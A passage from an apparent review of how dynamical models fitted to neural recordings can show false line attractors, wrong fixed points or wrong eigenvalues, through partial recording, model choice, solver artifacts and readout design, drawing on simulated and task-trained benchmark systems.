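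When the recorded units are several neighbours at the end of the chain, the student has the correct weights into all of them except the one that receives input from the hidden part. Qian and colleagues show that as the hidden part grows, the student approaches a short chain whose first unit excites itself with a weight of 1. Its largest eigenvalue tends to 1 and the others tend to 0, so in the limit the student has a line attractor.

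The other eigenvalues fall slowly because the eigenvalues of a chain are very sensitive to small errors. An error of size ε in the weights of a chain of d units can produce eigenvalues of about ε^(1/d). With 25 units, an error of 0.01 can produce eigenvalues of about 0.83. Accordingly, in simulations with 25 recorded units, the student's two longest time constants separated clearly only when the teacher exceeded a threshold size.

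The slowness in these fits is partly real. For the last unit of the 500-unit chain, the area under the activity's autocorrelation curve, which equals the time constant for simple exponential decay, is about 20τ, not far from the fitted 25τ. But the student produces this slowness by the wrong mechanism. In the true circuit, a push to the last unit alone would die away in about τ, whereas the student predicts 25τ.

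### Symmetric circuits

If B is symmetric, so that any two units affect each other equally, partial recording doesn't lengthen the time constants. Qian and colleagues prove this for the broader class of normal matrices, defined by BB′ = B′B. In a normal circuit, patterns belonging to different eigenvalues are perpendicular, and each decays without driving the others. With no penalty on the weights, the real parts of the student's eigenvalues lie between the smallest and largest real parts of the teacher's.

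The reason is clearest for a symmetric circuit with one recorded unit. In that case, Â is a weighted average of the teacher's eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Each pattern's weight is its squared share in the recorded unit divided by 1 − λ, so slow patterns get more weight.

For symmetric teachers, the student's second-largest eigenvalue never exceeds the teacher's. If the teacher is a good enough line attractor, the student's largest eigenvalue also stays close to 1. The gap between the student's two largest eigenvalues therefore remains even under heavy undersampling. In simulations with 5% of the units recorded, the student also recovered the line attractor from a limited recording.

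It recovered the attractor's existence, however, and not its time constant. Suppose the slow pattern is spread evenly over the units, its eigenvalue is 0.999, and all other eigenvalues are 0. If the recording includes a fraction p of the units, the formula gives a longest time constant of

τ(1 + 999p).

At 5% this is 51τ instead of 1,000τ. With τ = 20 milliseconds, a memory that lasts 20 seconds would appear to last about one second, and many people would no longer call it a line attractor.

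Learning about the hidden part of a symmetric circuit is possible in principle but requires much more data than learning about the recorded part. *Symmetric Linear Dynamical Systems are Learnable from Few Observations* (2025) shows that the number of time points needed to learn the connections among the recorded units grows only as log N, where N is the size of the system. The number grows as N² log N for quantities that involve the connections to hidden units, and as N⁴ log N for those that also involve connections among the hidden units.

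### Strong one-way connections

Most neural circuits are probably not normal. *Non-normality, reactivity, and intrinsic stochasticity in neural dynamics* (2018) explains why with a model of one excitatory and one inhibitory population. Rewriting the equations in terms of the sum and difference of the two activities shows that, despite the circuit's feedback, the difference drives the sum but not the other way around. None of the simulated networks in *Identifying Feedforward and Feedback Controllable Subspaces of Neural Population Dynamics* (2024) could be completely normal, because they obeyed Dale's law, by which a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. One-way wiring between groups of neurons is another source of non-normality, according to *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025).

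A long chain isn't necessary for the fault. In the two-unit chain, give the connection a weight w instead of 1. The same calculation gives

Â = w²/(w² + 2),

and a fitted time constant of (1 + w²/2)τ. With w = 10, that is 0.98 and 51τ. A fitted time constant of 51τ can therefore come from a symmetric circuit whose longest time constant is 1,000τ, or from a pair of units that both have a time constant of τ. The recording of the pair also covers half of the circuit.

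This pair is the smallest example of a low-rank circuit, in which all the recurrent input falls into a few patterns. Neuroscientists often model the cortex with low-rank networks because they produce low-dimensional activity. Qian and colleagues studied teachers of the form B = MN′, where M and N each have r columns. The columns of N determine which activity patterns the network responds to, and those of M determine which patterns it produces in response. They made every column of M perpendicular to every column of N, so the network never responds to its own output and all eigenvalues of B are 0. If the weights are strong, r of the student's eigenvalues nevertheless approach 1.

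In recordings of limited length with weak noise, only r − 1 eigenvalues came close to 1. With 5% of the units recorded, a rank-2 teacher therefore produced a false line attractor, and a rank-3 teacher produced a false plane attractor (a two-dimensional sheet of nearly fixed points). Linear latent models fitted to the same activity with a more elaborate method also had a few greatly lengthened time constants.

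Qian and colleagues report that the students of these low-rank teachers reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly. That can't be true of every statistic, at least in long recordings. In the pair with w = 10, the recorded unit's activity has a correlation of only 0.04 with its own activity 5τ earlier, whereas the fitted model predicts 0.91. The fitting method doesn't penalise this discrepancy because it fits only moment-to-moment changes in activity. The same discrepancy must occur in the larger low-rank teachers, because their correlations also decay within several τ. Running the fitted model freely and comparing its correlations with the data over longer delays would therefore reveal this kind of false attractor, even if the true weights were unknown. This test would work much less well for the long chain, where the fluctuations really are slow.

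### False fixed points and limit cycles

In a linear model, the teacher and student both have a fixed point at zero, and the false attractor is only the student returning to it too slowly. In a nonlinear model, the same error can change the number of fixed points.

In a single unit with dx/dt = −x + a tanh(x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, the fixed points depend on the weight a. If a is 0.9, the only fixed point is 0, and it is stable. If a is 1.1, the fixed point at 0 is unstable and there are two stable ones, at about −0.55 and 0.55. Overestimating a true weight of 0.9 by 0.2 would therefore turn a unit with one resting state into a double well. A linear student can't have an eigenvalue above 1, because its activity would grow forever and contradict the recording. With tanh, the growth levels off, so this limit on the eigenvalue doesn't apply.

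With more units, the activity can also end up on a limit cycle, a closed loop that it repeats indefinitely. Qian and colleagues tested this with a nonlinear teacher of rank 2 whose nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.5i and 0.5 − 0.5i. Near zero, its activity spirals inwards with a time constant of 2τ. They fitted students with four methods:

- MAP (maximum a posteriori estimation), which is the regression described above, adapted to the nonlinear units. They recorded 10% of the units.
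- CORNN (convex optimization of recurrent neural networks), a fast method for a slightly different type of unit, for which they changed the teacher to match. They recorded 5%.
- BPTT (backpropagation through time), the standard way to train recurrent networks, which traces errors back through earlier time steps. They recorded 10%.
- FORCE, which corrects the weights continually while the network runs. They recorded 10%.

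All four gave the wrong attractors. Several overestimated the eigenvalues so much that the student had a limit cycle where the teacher had a stable resting state. In other tests, with nonlinear teachers of rank 3 and 5% of the units recorded, MAP students had extra stable fixed points or were missing some of the teacher's.

The agreement between methods makes it unlikely that one faulty algorithm causes the problem. It doesn't show how common the problem is, since Qian and colleagues chose teachers likely to cause it and describe their simulations as proofs of concept. The evidence from FORCE is a little weaker than the rest because they had to fit it to the first sixth of the recording. Fits to the whole recording missed the large initial changes in activity.

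### The smallest adequate model

Modellers usually choose the smallest number of latent dimensions that explains a set share of the variance. This rule favours attractors even if every neuron is recorded. A line attractor can hold a value for any length of time with one latent variable, while a chain needs roughly one more variable for every additional τ of memory. If both reproduce the data, the rule selects the line attractor because it needs fewer variables.

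The rule would select at most two latent dimensions for the two integrators, because variance measures the size of the activity in each direction, not its role in the circuit. A stage of the chain can contribute little variance and still be essential for passing the signal on.

The results by Ulusarslan and colleagues favoured few latent variables, but a model with too few must account for all the slow dynamics with the few eigenvalues it has. A sensible compromise is to fit models of several sizes and report whether the longest time constant stays the same. An attractor that appears only in the smallest adequate model deserves little confidence.

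*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a similar bias in networks trained on tasks, which tend towards solutions with as few fixed points and limit cycles as possible. A fitted model and a task-trained network could therefore agree on a line attractor because both are biased towards simple solutions, so comparing them is not an independent check on this bias.

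### Adding hidden units or past activity

Qian and colleagues tried to account for the unrecorded neurons by adding hidden units to a student trained with BPTT. They recorded 10% of a teacher with unstructured non-normal weights and gave the student 200 hidden units, but the eigenvalues were still too large. However, if the teacher had their usual 500 units, the 200 hidden units stood for 450 unrecorded ones, and the student was only half the teacher's size.

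In principle, a model with hidden units can recover the circuit's time constants. In the two-unit chain, the last unit's covariance with its own past is (3/2 + t/2)e^(−t) at delay t. This curve isn't a single exponential, so a model needs at least two variables to produce it. With unlimited data, both time constants of a two-variable model would have to be τ. For linear circuits driven by noise, the problem therefore comes partly from the fitting and from having finite data.

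In a long chain, even a tiny error in one weight can greatly change the eigenvalues. If a student had all 500 units and every weight right except for a false connection of 10⁻⁹ from the last unit back to the first, its largest eigenvalue would be 0.96 and its longest time constant 25τ. The line attractor score would not falsely indicate a line attractor, however, because hundreds of eigenvalues would have the same magnitude and the two longest time constants would be almost equal.

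*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) concludes that accurately estimating a system's hidden variables does not prove that a model has learned the right mechanism. The paper used the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic model of how a neuron generates a spike. Its models learned from the current and the voltage, without access to the variables that describe the cell's ion channels.

Another remedy, delay embedding, replaces each measurement with a list of the present value and several earlier ones, on the principle that the past activity of the recorded units contains information about the unrecorded ones. Qian and colleagues applied it to both integrators, using 5, 10 or 20 delays at three spacings, and plotted the two directions with the most variance. The plots didn't appear to distinguish the line attractor from the chain.

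This was a weak test of the method. The longest embedding reached back only about 4τ in a trial of 50τ, and two directions may not be enough to show the difference. Qian and colleagues leave a closer look to future work. They also object more generally that delay embeddings can reveal the shape and dimension of the dynamics but not how the variables are connected.

### Recording more neurons

In the simulations by Qian and colleagues, the false line attractors appeared when the recording covered a small fraction of the circuit, and complete recording removes the error from the regression. The fraction that must be recorded depends on the circuit. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses recordings of 189 of the 302 neurons in the nematode *C. elegans*. The paper proves that any coupling inferred from a subset of neurons combines the average true coupling with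 a bias from the hidden ones, and argues that this bias is much smaller in the worm because few neurons are missing. That is plausible, but the pair with w = 10 shows that a single hidden neuron can cause a large error if its connection is strong.

Even without any bias, a small sample causes errors of its own. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, analysed a network whose single latent variable behaves like the double well. Two weights describe each neuron: how strongly it responds to the latent variable and how strongly it contributes to it. The rate at which small deviations from 0 grow depends on the average product of these weights over all neurons. Dinc and colleagues assumed that the experimenter knows both weights exactly for every recorded neuron and uses the average over those neurons instead. The typical error, as a multiple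 of the true growth rate, is

((T + τ)/τ) × (√(1 + r²)/r) × √(1/n − 1/N),

where T is the timescale of the latent variable, r the correlation between the two weights, and n the number of recorded neurons out of N. For a million neurons with τ = 1 millisecond and r = 0.9, the formula gives:

| Neurons recorded | Error when T = 100 milliseconds | Error when T = 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 47 |
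| 10,000 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 900,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

An error above 1 can easily make a positive growth rate look negative. The fixed point at 0 then appears stable and the two wells disappear. In a simulation with a million neurons, Dinc and colleagues found that every reconstruction from about 10% of the neurons or more kept its two wells, while sparser ones could lose them. This 10% isn't a general rule, because a circuit that is ten times slower has an error about ten times larger at the same sampling fraction, as the table shows.

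The two kinds of error need different remedies. The sampling error that Dinc and colleagues studied is random, so it averages out over repeated recordings of different neurons, but the bias in the chain remains. If three experiments each record a different unit of the three-unit chain, they give eigenvalues of 0, 1/3 and 7/15. None of these is too low, so their average is too high, and more experiments of the same kind would not lower it.

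Combining the recordings before fitting would help more than averaging the fits. The regression uses only the covariances between pairs of neurons, at the same moment and one time step apart. If every pair appears together in at least one session, the experimenter can assemble the complete matrices and, for a linear circuit driven by noise, recover B without bias. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) takes a covariance-based approach to sessions that each record a different subset of neurons. However, a circuit of 500 neurons has 124,750 pairs, and a session with 25 neurons covers only 300 of them. Even if no pair were recorded twice, covering them all would take at least 416 sessions, and the circuit's connections would have to stay the same throughout.

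## Tests on systems with known equations

A fitted model can have the wrong fixed points even when the recording includes every variable of the system. To find out when this happens, researchers generate artificial recordings from textbook equations, whose fixed points can be calculated, and fit models to them. These recordings involve no hidden neurons or unknown inputs, so the remaining possible causes of error are the model class, the training and the regions that the activity never reached.

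### Spikes from chaotic systems

Much of this work builds on a comparison that Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath published in 2022, in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*. They used three systems with three variables each, named after Arneodo, Rössler and Lorenz. The Arneodo system, for example, is

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = z, dz/dt = 5.5x − 4.5y − z − x³.

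All three are chaotic, which means that the activity never settles or repeats, and tiny differences in the starting state grow until the trajectories have nothing in common. Their fixed points are all unstable. With the parameters that Sedler and colleagues used, they are:

| System | Fixed point | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Arneodo | Centre, x = 0 | 0.89 and −0.94 ± 2.30i |
| Arneodo | Outer pair, x = ±2.35 | −1.83 and 0.41 ± 2.42i |
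| Lorenz | Centre, x = 0 | 11.8, −2.7 and −22.8 |
| Lorenz | Outer pair, x = ±8.49 | −13.9 and 0.09 ± 10.2i |
| Rössler | Near the origin | −5.69 and 0.10 ± 1.00i |
| Rössler | Far away, at (5.7, −28.5, 28.5) | 0.19 and a pair near ±5.43i |

To simulate a recording from a trajectory, they generated spikes for 10 neurons. For each neuron, they combined the three variables with random weights, converted the result to a firing rate with an exponential, and drew spikes at random at that rate. Each dataset had 1,600 segments of 70 time steps, with a fifth held back for validation. The neurons fired about 1.6 spikes per step. With the 20-millisecond steps common for real recordings, that would be 80 spikes per second, so these data contain more spikes than a typical recording would.

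They fitted two kinds of model. In both, an encoder network estimates the starting state from a segment's spikes, and the model then runs without further data. The first kind is a gated recurrent unit network, or GRU, in which gates control how much of its old value each unit keeps. It has one latent dimension per unit, so it can express a more complicated rule only by adding dimensions. The second kind is a neural differential equation, in which a separate feedforward network calculates the state's rate of change from its current value. That network can be made larger without adding latent dimensions. With three latent dimensions, the GRU's rule has 36 parameters, and the differential equation's rule, with 128 hidden units, has 899.

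### Rate R² and state R²

Two scores compare a fit with the truth. Rate R² measures reconstruction. For one neuron with true rate y, average rate ȳ and predicted rate ŷ, it is

1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

and the score is the average over neurons. State R² looks for invented activity. It takes the best affine map from the true latent states to the model's latent states and reports how much of the variance in the model's states this map explains.

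The direction of the map affects the score. If a model contains the three true variables and three invented ones that are unrelated to them but have the same variance, its state R² is 0.5. Mapping from the model to the truth would instead give a score of 1, because the regression could give the invented variables zero weight. *LFADS* (2016), an influential earlier paper on recurrent models of spiking data, used that more forgiving direction in its Lorenz test. However, a model that kept only one of the three true variables would also have a state R² of 1. Its rate R² would be poor, so the two scores should be used together.

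Many studies still report only reconstruction accuracy. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes simulated Lorenz spikes as a standard benchmark and compares predicted firing rates with true ones. Accurate rates don't establish that the fixed points are right. State R² can also be low when the fixed points are right, because a nonlinear change of coordinates lowers the score but preserves the fixed points and their eigenvalues.

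On the Arneodo data, the GRU needed ten dimensions to match the reconstruction quality of the three-dimensional differential-equation model. The GRU's state R² changed little as units were added and peaked at 0.69 with 50 units, compared with 0.94 for the differential-equation model. So even in the best GRU, almost a third of the latent variance could not be predicted linearly from the state of the system that generated the data.

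Researchers cannot calculate state R² for a real recording, so they have to choose a model by how well it reconstructs the data. The differential equation's fit to the Arneodo and Rössler data improved sharply up to three dimensions and little after that, which correctly points to three dimensions. For the Lorenz system, which also has three, models with five or ten dimensions fitted substantially better than those with three. Sedler and colleagues suspect that chaos is responsible, because small errors grow fastest in the Lorenz system and extra dimensions may help a model correct a slightly wrong starting state.

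### Right number, wrong eigenvalues

Sedler and colleagues then searched representative models for fixed points, starting from 1,024 states on each model's own trajectories. The eigenvalues at the fixed points depended on the model class, but the number of fixed points barely did. Every model with good reconstruction had three for Arneodo, three for Lorenz and one for Rössler.

The three-dimensional differential equation matched most of the true fixed points well. The large GRUs, with 10 units for Arneodo and 25 for the other two systems, had fixed points with many extra attracting directions. These let the encoder place the starting state far from the region where the activity normally moves, and the state then decayed into that region. A neuroscientist who fitted such a model to a real recording might report that the circuit strongly corrects disturbances in a dozen directions, when those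 directions only served to bring the model's starting state into the normal region. Larger differential equations had a milder version of this fault, with extra decaying oscillations.

GRUs with only three units could not fit the data, and their fixed points also matched the true ones poorly. The paper gives the example of outer fixed points where oscillations grow in the model but decay in the true system. This description can't be right, because the paper's equations give growing oscillations at the outer points of both the Arneodo and Lorenz systems. In the Lorenz system, though, the true oscillations grow by only about 6% per turn, so a very small error would be enough to reverse the stability of those points.

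The comparison is somewhat lenient because Sedler and colleagues used the eigenvalues both to match learned points to true points and to compare the matched points. This probably made little difference with at most three points per system, but in a model with dozens of fixed points it would make the agreement look better than it is.

Their ablations show what gives the differential equation its advantage. They started from a version that moves in discrete steps, which performed about as well as the continuous one, and removed one component at a time:

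- Without the skip connection, which adds each predicted change to the previous state, the network has to predict the whole next state from scratch. Performance fell badly.
- Replacing the separate feedforward network with the single layer of an ordinary recurrent network did similar damage.
- Training on whole segments from the start, instead of gradually lengthening them, did little harm.

The first component helps because successive states are close together, which makes the small change between them easier to learn. The second helps because a three-dimensional system can follow a rule too complicated for three recurrent units. But these ablations were scored only by rate R². They explain why one model class fits in few dimensions, but we can only infer that the same components improve the eigenvalues.

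### Fixed points that the activity never approaches

Every model missed the second Rössler fixed point because the training data did not cover the region around it. The point has y = −28.5 (see the table), while y never falls below about −11 on the attractor. Göring and colleagues analysed this situation, in which the data leave the system's behaviour undetermined. The models also did poorly on the central Lorenz point, which few trajectories approach.

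A fitted model can have accurate fixed points even in regions where it had no training data. *Dynamical system analysis of a data-driven model constructed by reservoir computing* (2021) fitted the Lorenz system with a reservoir computer, a large random recurrent network in which only the output weights are trained. The model reproduced all three fixed points close to their true positions, although they lay outside the training data. By contrast, in *A probabilistic approach to drift estimation from stochastic data* (2024), trajectories of two reconstructed systems got stuck in a false fixed point, which the paper attributes to its technique for evaluating the fitted rule outside the sample. Without the true equations, one could not have told which extrapolation was correct.

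In *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) varied the forcing of Lorenz-84, a small model of atmospheric circulation, so that the same equations settled into a fixed point, a cycle or chaos. They tried to recover the equations from the settled activity. Data from the fixed-point regime gave poor results even when the list of candidate terms contained only the true ones. Activity that stays at a fixed point shows its location but not how the system returns to it, so estimating the eigenvalues requires trials that approach the point from different directions.

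*Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) fitted 50 trials of spikes from the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system that circles around an unstable spiral point, and recovered that point. This is easier than it looks, because any smooth two-dimensional flow with a closed loop must have a fixed point inside the loop. Any two-dimensional model that reproduces the oscillation will therefore have a fixed point, so only the point's eigenvalues test the model. The method's estimate of its own uncertainty about the flow at every state is more useful, since it could help users identify fixed points that lie in regions with little data.

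### Limits from the architecture and the solver

For some model classes, one can calculate the maximum number of fixed points in advance. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) study networks in which most units are linear and P units switch between two linear pieces. The switches divide the state space into at most 2^P regions, and because the rule is linear within each region, each ordinarily contains at most one fixed point. A model therefore needs at least log₂Q switching units to reproduce a system with Q isolated fixed points. One version of the Chua circuit, a chaotic electronic oscillator, has five fixed points, so a model of it needs at least three switching units. A model with only two would miss at least one fixed point, however good the data.

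Training can fail even when a model has enough units. In some of Tamura and Tanaka's tasks, training the smallest sufficient model directly almost never worked, so a missing fixed point in a small model may only mean that the training failed. They got much better results by training a larger model first, making some of its switching units linear, and retraining. This procedure does not merge regions that contain different fixed points, but those are the larger model's fixed points, so it would also protect a spurious one.

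The solver can cause a stranger error. Differential equations give speeds, and a numerical solver has to turn them into predicted states. Training makes the solver's output match the data, so the learned speeds compensate for whatever the solver gets wrong. Lu and Tsai (2025), in *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, work this out for dx/dt = λx. If the data and the solver both move in steps of h, the learned eigenvalue λ̂ satisfies

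p(λ̂h) = e^(λh),

where p is the factor by which the solver multiplies the state in one step. Take a true eigenvalue of −1 + 12.6i, a decaying oscillation, and h = 0.1, which gives about five samples per turn. Solving the equation for three common solvers gives:

| Solver | p(ξ) | Learned eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1 + ξ | −7.2 + 8.6i |
| Implicit Euler | 1/(1 − ξ) | 6.6 + 10.5i |
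| Implicit midpoint | (1 + ξ/2)/(1 − ξ/2) | −1.5 + 14.5i |

All three fit the data perfectly. The first makes the decay seven times too fast, and the second turns a stable fixed point into an unstable one. Lu and Tsai produced the same kind of reversal with a damped pendulum and a popular fourth-order solver. The fit was good, but when the learned equation was solved accurately, the pendulum swung wider and wider. Higher-order explicit solvers can make this worse. Lu and Tsai recommend the implicit midpoint rule, which at least never gets the sign of the growth rate wrong in the linear case.

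The learned equation is wrong here, but the full step that the solver takes has the correct eigenvalue, e^(λh). Calculating stability from the step used in training therefore avoids the error. Sedler and colleagues compared discrete-time Jacobians, which also works as long as the Jacobians describe that same step.

### Curved readouts and ODIN

The 2022 simulations also made the readout easy to fit, because the logarithms of the firing rates were linear in the latent state, whereas real neurons saturate. Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, therefore passed the Arneodo activity through a different S-shaped curve for each of 12 neurons, ranging from nearly straight to nearly a step. They then fitted neural differential equations with three readouts: a linear one, an ordinary feedforward network,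 and the approximately injective readout described earlier. They call the model with the injective readout ODIN.

With the correct three dimensions, the average state R² was 0.70 for the linear readout, 0.89 for the feedforward network and 0.93 for ODIN. With more dimensions, the feedforward network deteriorated quickly, but ODIN did not. This makes injectivity useful in practice, because nobody knows the true dimension of a real circuit. A different injective architecture gave similar results, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on ODIN's details.

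Linear readouts hid much of the latent activity when Versteeg and colleagues returned to data with a linear embedding and gave the model ten latent dimensions. The effective rank of the readout, roughly the number of latent directions that noticeably affect the predicted rates, was 3.7. About six of the ten dimensions therefore had almost no direct effect on the rates, yet models with spare dimensions reconstructed the data better than three-dimensional ones. The hidden dimensions evidently helped by influencing the visible ones, much like the extra variable w in the double-well example.

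The central fixed point of the Arneodo system is a saddle, where nearby activity spirals in and then leaves along a single direction. The three-dimensional model with a linear readout put all three fixed points in about the right places and got the eigenvalues of the outer two approximately correct, but it had no rotation at the central point. A linear readout from three dimensions can produce only a flat three-dimensional slice of the space of log rates, while the simulated activity lay on a curved surface. The model could not fit that surface exactly, and part of the error distorted its dynamics.

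ODIN recovered the rotation, but so did the feedforward readout, which isn't constrained to be injective. Both recovered the central fixed point because they are nonlinear. The comparison of fixed points covered only models with the correct dimension, where injectivity matters least, so it gives no direct evidence that injectivity prevents spurious fixed points in models with too many dimensions. The search was also permissive. It accepted values of q up to 0.007 and merged candidates less than one unit apart, whereas the 2022 study limited the squared speed to 10⁻¹⁰ and used a merging distance of 0.001. Versteeg and colleagues report that the rejected candidates were much faster than the accepted ones, which makes false acceptances less likely, but two real fixed points less than one unit apart would have counted as one.

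On recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, a ten-dimensional ODIN predicted held-out neurons better than a 25-dimensional model with a linear readout (0.333 against 0.287 bits per spike), and a 100-dimensional recurrent model did better than both. Selecting by reconstruction alone would therefore favor the recurrent model, even though large recurrent models were the ones with superfluous attracting directions in the simulations.

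### Recovering the states but not their dynamics

State R² compares states, and fixed points depend on how states change. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* by Zang, Hao and Cai (September 2026) measures the two separately. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, three gates called n, m and h control the currents through a neuron's membrane. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that moves towards a value set by the voltage V:

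dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x)/τ(V), where x is n, m or h.

*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* fitted models to 2,600 simulated experiments, using only the current and the voltage. The cleanest test uses voltage clamp, in which the experimenter sets the voltage and measures the current. The m gate is by far the fastest gate, with time constants between 0.008 and 0.5 milliseconds in the samples used for the test.

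After training, Zang and colleagues fitted a decoder r that estimates the gates from the model's latent state z and the voltage. To see how fast the decoded gates move according to the model, they applied the chain rule:

speed of the decoded gates = (∂r/∂z)(dz/dt) + (∂r/∂V)(dV/dt).

They compared this speed with the true speed at 39,616 points where the voltage was constant. The decoded values of m had an R² of 0.992 to 0.994, but the speeds of m at the same points had an R² of only 0.27 in models with three latent variables, 0.30 with five and 0.11 with six.

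The score for the values is less impressive than it sounds, because the m gate follows the voltage so quickly that the imposed voltage alone predicts it with an R² of 0.976. The procedure alone does not explain the low score for the speeds. When Zang and colleagues replaced the model's latent state with the true gates, transformed by a known invertible map, the same procedure gave an R² for the speed of m of 0.995 for an affine map and 0.970 for a curved one.

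An exact identity shows how good values and bad speeds can coexist. Write x for the true gate, x̂ for the decoded one, v̂ for the model's speed and f for the Hodgkin–Huxley speed. Then

v̂ − f(x) = [v̂ − f(x̂)] − (x̂ − x)/τ.

The bracketed term is the model's departure from the correct rule at the decoded state. The last term is the error in the decoded value divided by τ. An error of 0.01 in a gate's value therefore changes its speed by 0.002 per millisecond if the time constant is 5 milliseconds, and by 0.2 per millisecond if it is 0.05 milliseconds. The two terms can also cancel or add up, so models with almost identical scores for the values can have very different errors in the speeds.

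A further test makes it unlikely that the model has the right rule and only slightly misplaced states, an explanation the previous result leaves open. The test starts from the decoded value and compares the model's next 0.1-millisecond step with the step the true equations would take from the same value. Misplaced states can't lower the model's score here, and it still did badly. The table gives the R² for the m gate in four architectures. S4D is a modern sequence model, the latent ODE is a neural differential equation, and the structured model has built-in assumptions about how gates and currents behave.

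| Model | Decoded value | Speed | Next step from the decoded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, 3 latent variables | 0.992 | 0.269 | 0.140 |
| S4D, 5 latent variables | 0.993 | 0.406 | 0.335 |
| GRU, 5 latent variables | 0.991 | 0.205 | 0.174 |
| Latent ODE, 2 latent variables | 0.983 | 0.060 | −0.034 |

Neither a larger decoder nor retraining the models on data with finer time steps reliably closed the gap. Training the decoder to match speeds as well as values reduced the error in the speeds somewhat but made the decoded values less accurate. All these results still concern a model together with its decoder, because latent states must be translated into gate values before a gate's speed has any meaning.

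Zang and colleagues measured flow fields and did not search for or count fixed points, but their results are still relevant to them. At a constant voltage, each true gate has one stable fixed point, x∞(V), with an eigenvalue of −1/τ. When they summarised the model's flow for m as a simple relaxation, the resting value was still informative, but the time constant was several times too long. They treat this summary only as a description, because the decoded speed also depended on other latent variables. The result resembles that for the chaotic systems, where the models had the right number of fixed points but the wrong rates around them.

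The structured model with three latent variables did much better on the slower gates, with an R² for the speed of 0.90 for n and 0.74 for h. Most claims about memory concern slow directions, so the failure with m weakens them less than it weakens claims about how quickly a circuit corrects a disturbance.

Even an accurate flow field can have inaccurate eigenvalues, because eigenvalues depend on the field's slopes. Adding an error of 0.01 sin(200x) to the double well changes the speed by at most 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 2, which is as large as the true slope at the stable points. *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) found this problem in neural differential equations fitted to the Lorenz system. Models trained in the usual way learned the flow about as accurately as models also trained to match the Jacobian, but their slopes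 and long-run behaviour were wrong. Matching the Jacobian during training solved the problem, but it requires Jacobians to train on, which recordings of neural activity don't include.

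## Tests on networks trained to perform tasks

The Lorenz and Arneodo systems receive no input and perform no task. A neural circuit turns outside signals into behaviour, so its activity mixes its own dynamics with the effects of its inputs. A network trained to perform a task also turns inputs into behaviour, but researchers know its weights and inputs, so they can still compare its fixed points with those of a fitted model.

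Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, called chaotic attractors poor proxies for neural circuits, partly because unpredictable dynamics would make behaviour unreliable. In the final version, which appeared in October 2026 with "Toolkit" replacing "Benchmark" in the title, they present task-trained networks as a complement to chaotic systems, not a replacement. One of their five networks is close to chaos.

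Networks trained on the same task can have different fixed points. Networks that learn to integrate evidence in two contexts usually develop two line attractors, but *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes a network that solved this task without moving along fixed or slow points. A fair test therefore compares the fitted model with the particular network that generated its data, rather than with the usual solution to the task.

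### A one-bit memory

The simplest example in the Toolkit paper is a one-bit memory, whose output must match the sign of the latest input pulse. The double well with an input u can do this. Its stable fixed points at −1 and 1 store the two values, and the unstable one at 0 separates them. A pulse of height 1 switches the bit from −1 to 1 if it lasts at least about 1.4 time units, the time needed to carry the state past 0. A pulse weaker than 0.385 never switches it, because the fixed point on the left still exists during the pulse.

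Versteeg and colleagues sketch three ways in which a model fitted to such a memory can fail. Each is easy to write as an equation:

| Model | Rule | Fixed points when the input is zero |
|---|---|---|
| True memory | dz/dt = z − z³ + u | −1 and 1 (stable), 0 (unstable) |
| Underfitted | dz/dt = u | Every value of z |
| With an invented feature | The true rule, plus dw/dt = w − w³ + [z]₊ | Seven, of which three are stable |
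| With misattributed dynamics | dz/dt = −z + û, where û is an inferred input | 0 (stable) |

The underfitted model is linear. A pulse of height 1 lasting two time units correctly moves its state from −1 to 1, but a second positive pulse moves it to 3, while the true memory stays near 1. The model's fixed points form a line attractor, which the true system lacks.

In the model with an invented feature, the readout ignores the extra variable w. Suppose z and w both start at −1. If the bit stays on for a few time units, z makes w positive, and w stays positive after the bit goes off. The model predicts the recording perfectly, but it has three stable states instead of two: never on, on, and off after having been on. A researcher who assumed the circuit had the same states would conclude that it remembers whether the bit has ever been on.

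Fitting the last model means estimating the input as well as the rule. If the estimate is û = 2z − z³ + u, then −z + û equals z − z³ + u, and the model reproduces the activity exactly. But û is 1 when the bit is on and −1 when it is off, so the memory is in the inferred input, and the model's own dynamics only pull z back to 0.

### Five simulated circuits

The Toolkit provides simulated recordings from five trained networks:

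| Dataset | Task | Dynamics of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Three-Bit Flip-Flop | Remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three channels | Stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, unstable ones along its edges |
| MultiTask | Fifteen cognitive tasks, such as remembering a direction | In the direction task, a ring of stable fixed points that rotates when the network has to respond |
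| RandomTarget | Move a simulated arm with six muscles to a target, despite bumps | Not well understood, but similar to a feedback controller |
| PhaseCodedMemory | Remember which of two stimuli occurred, by shifting an oscillation relative to a reference rhythm | Overlapping loops that differ in phase |
| ChaoticDelayedMatching | Report whether two successive cues match | Small deviations grow in the latent state but shrink in the output |

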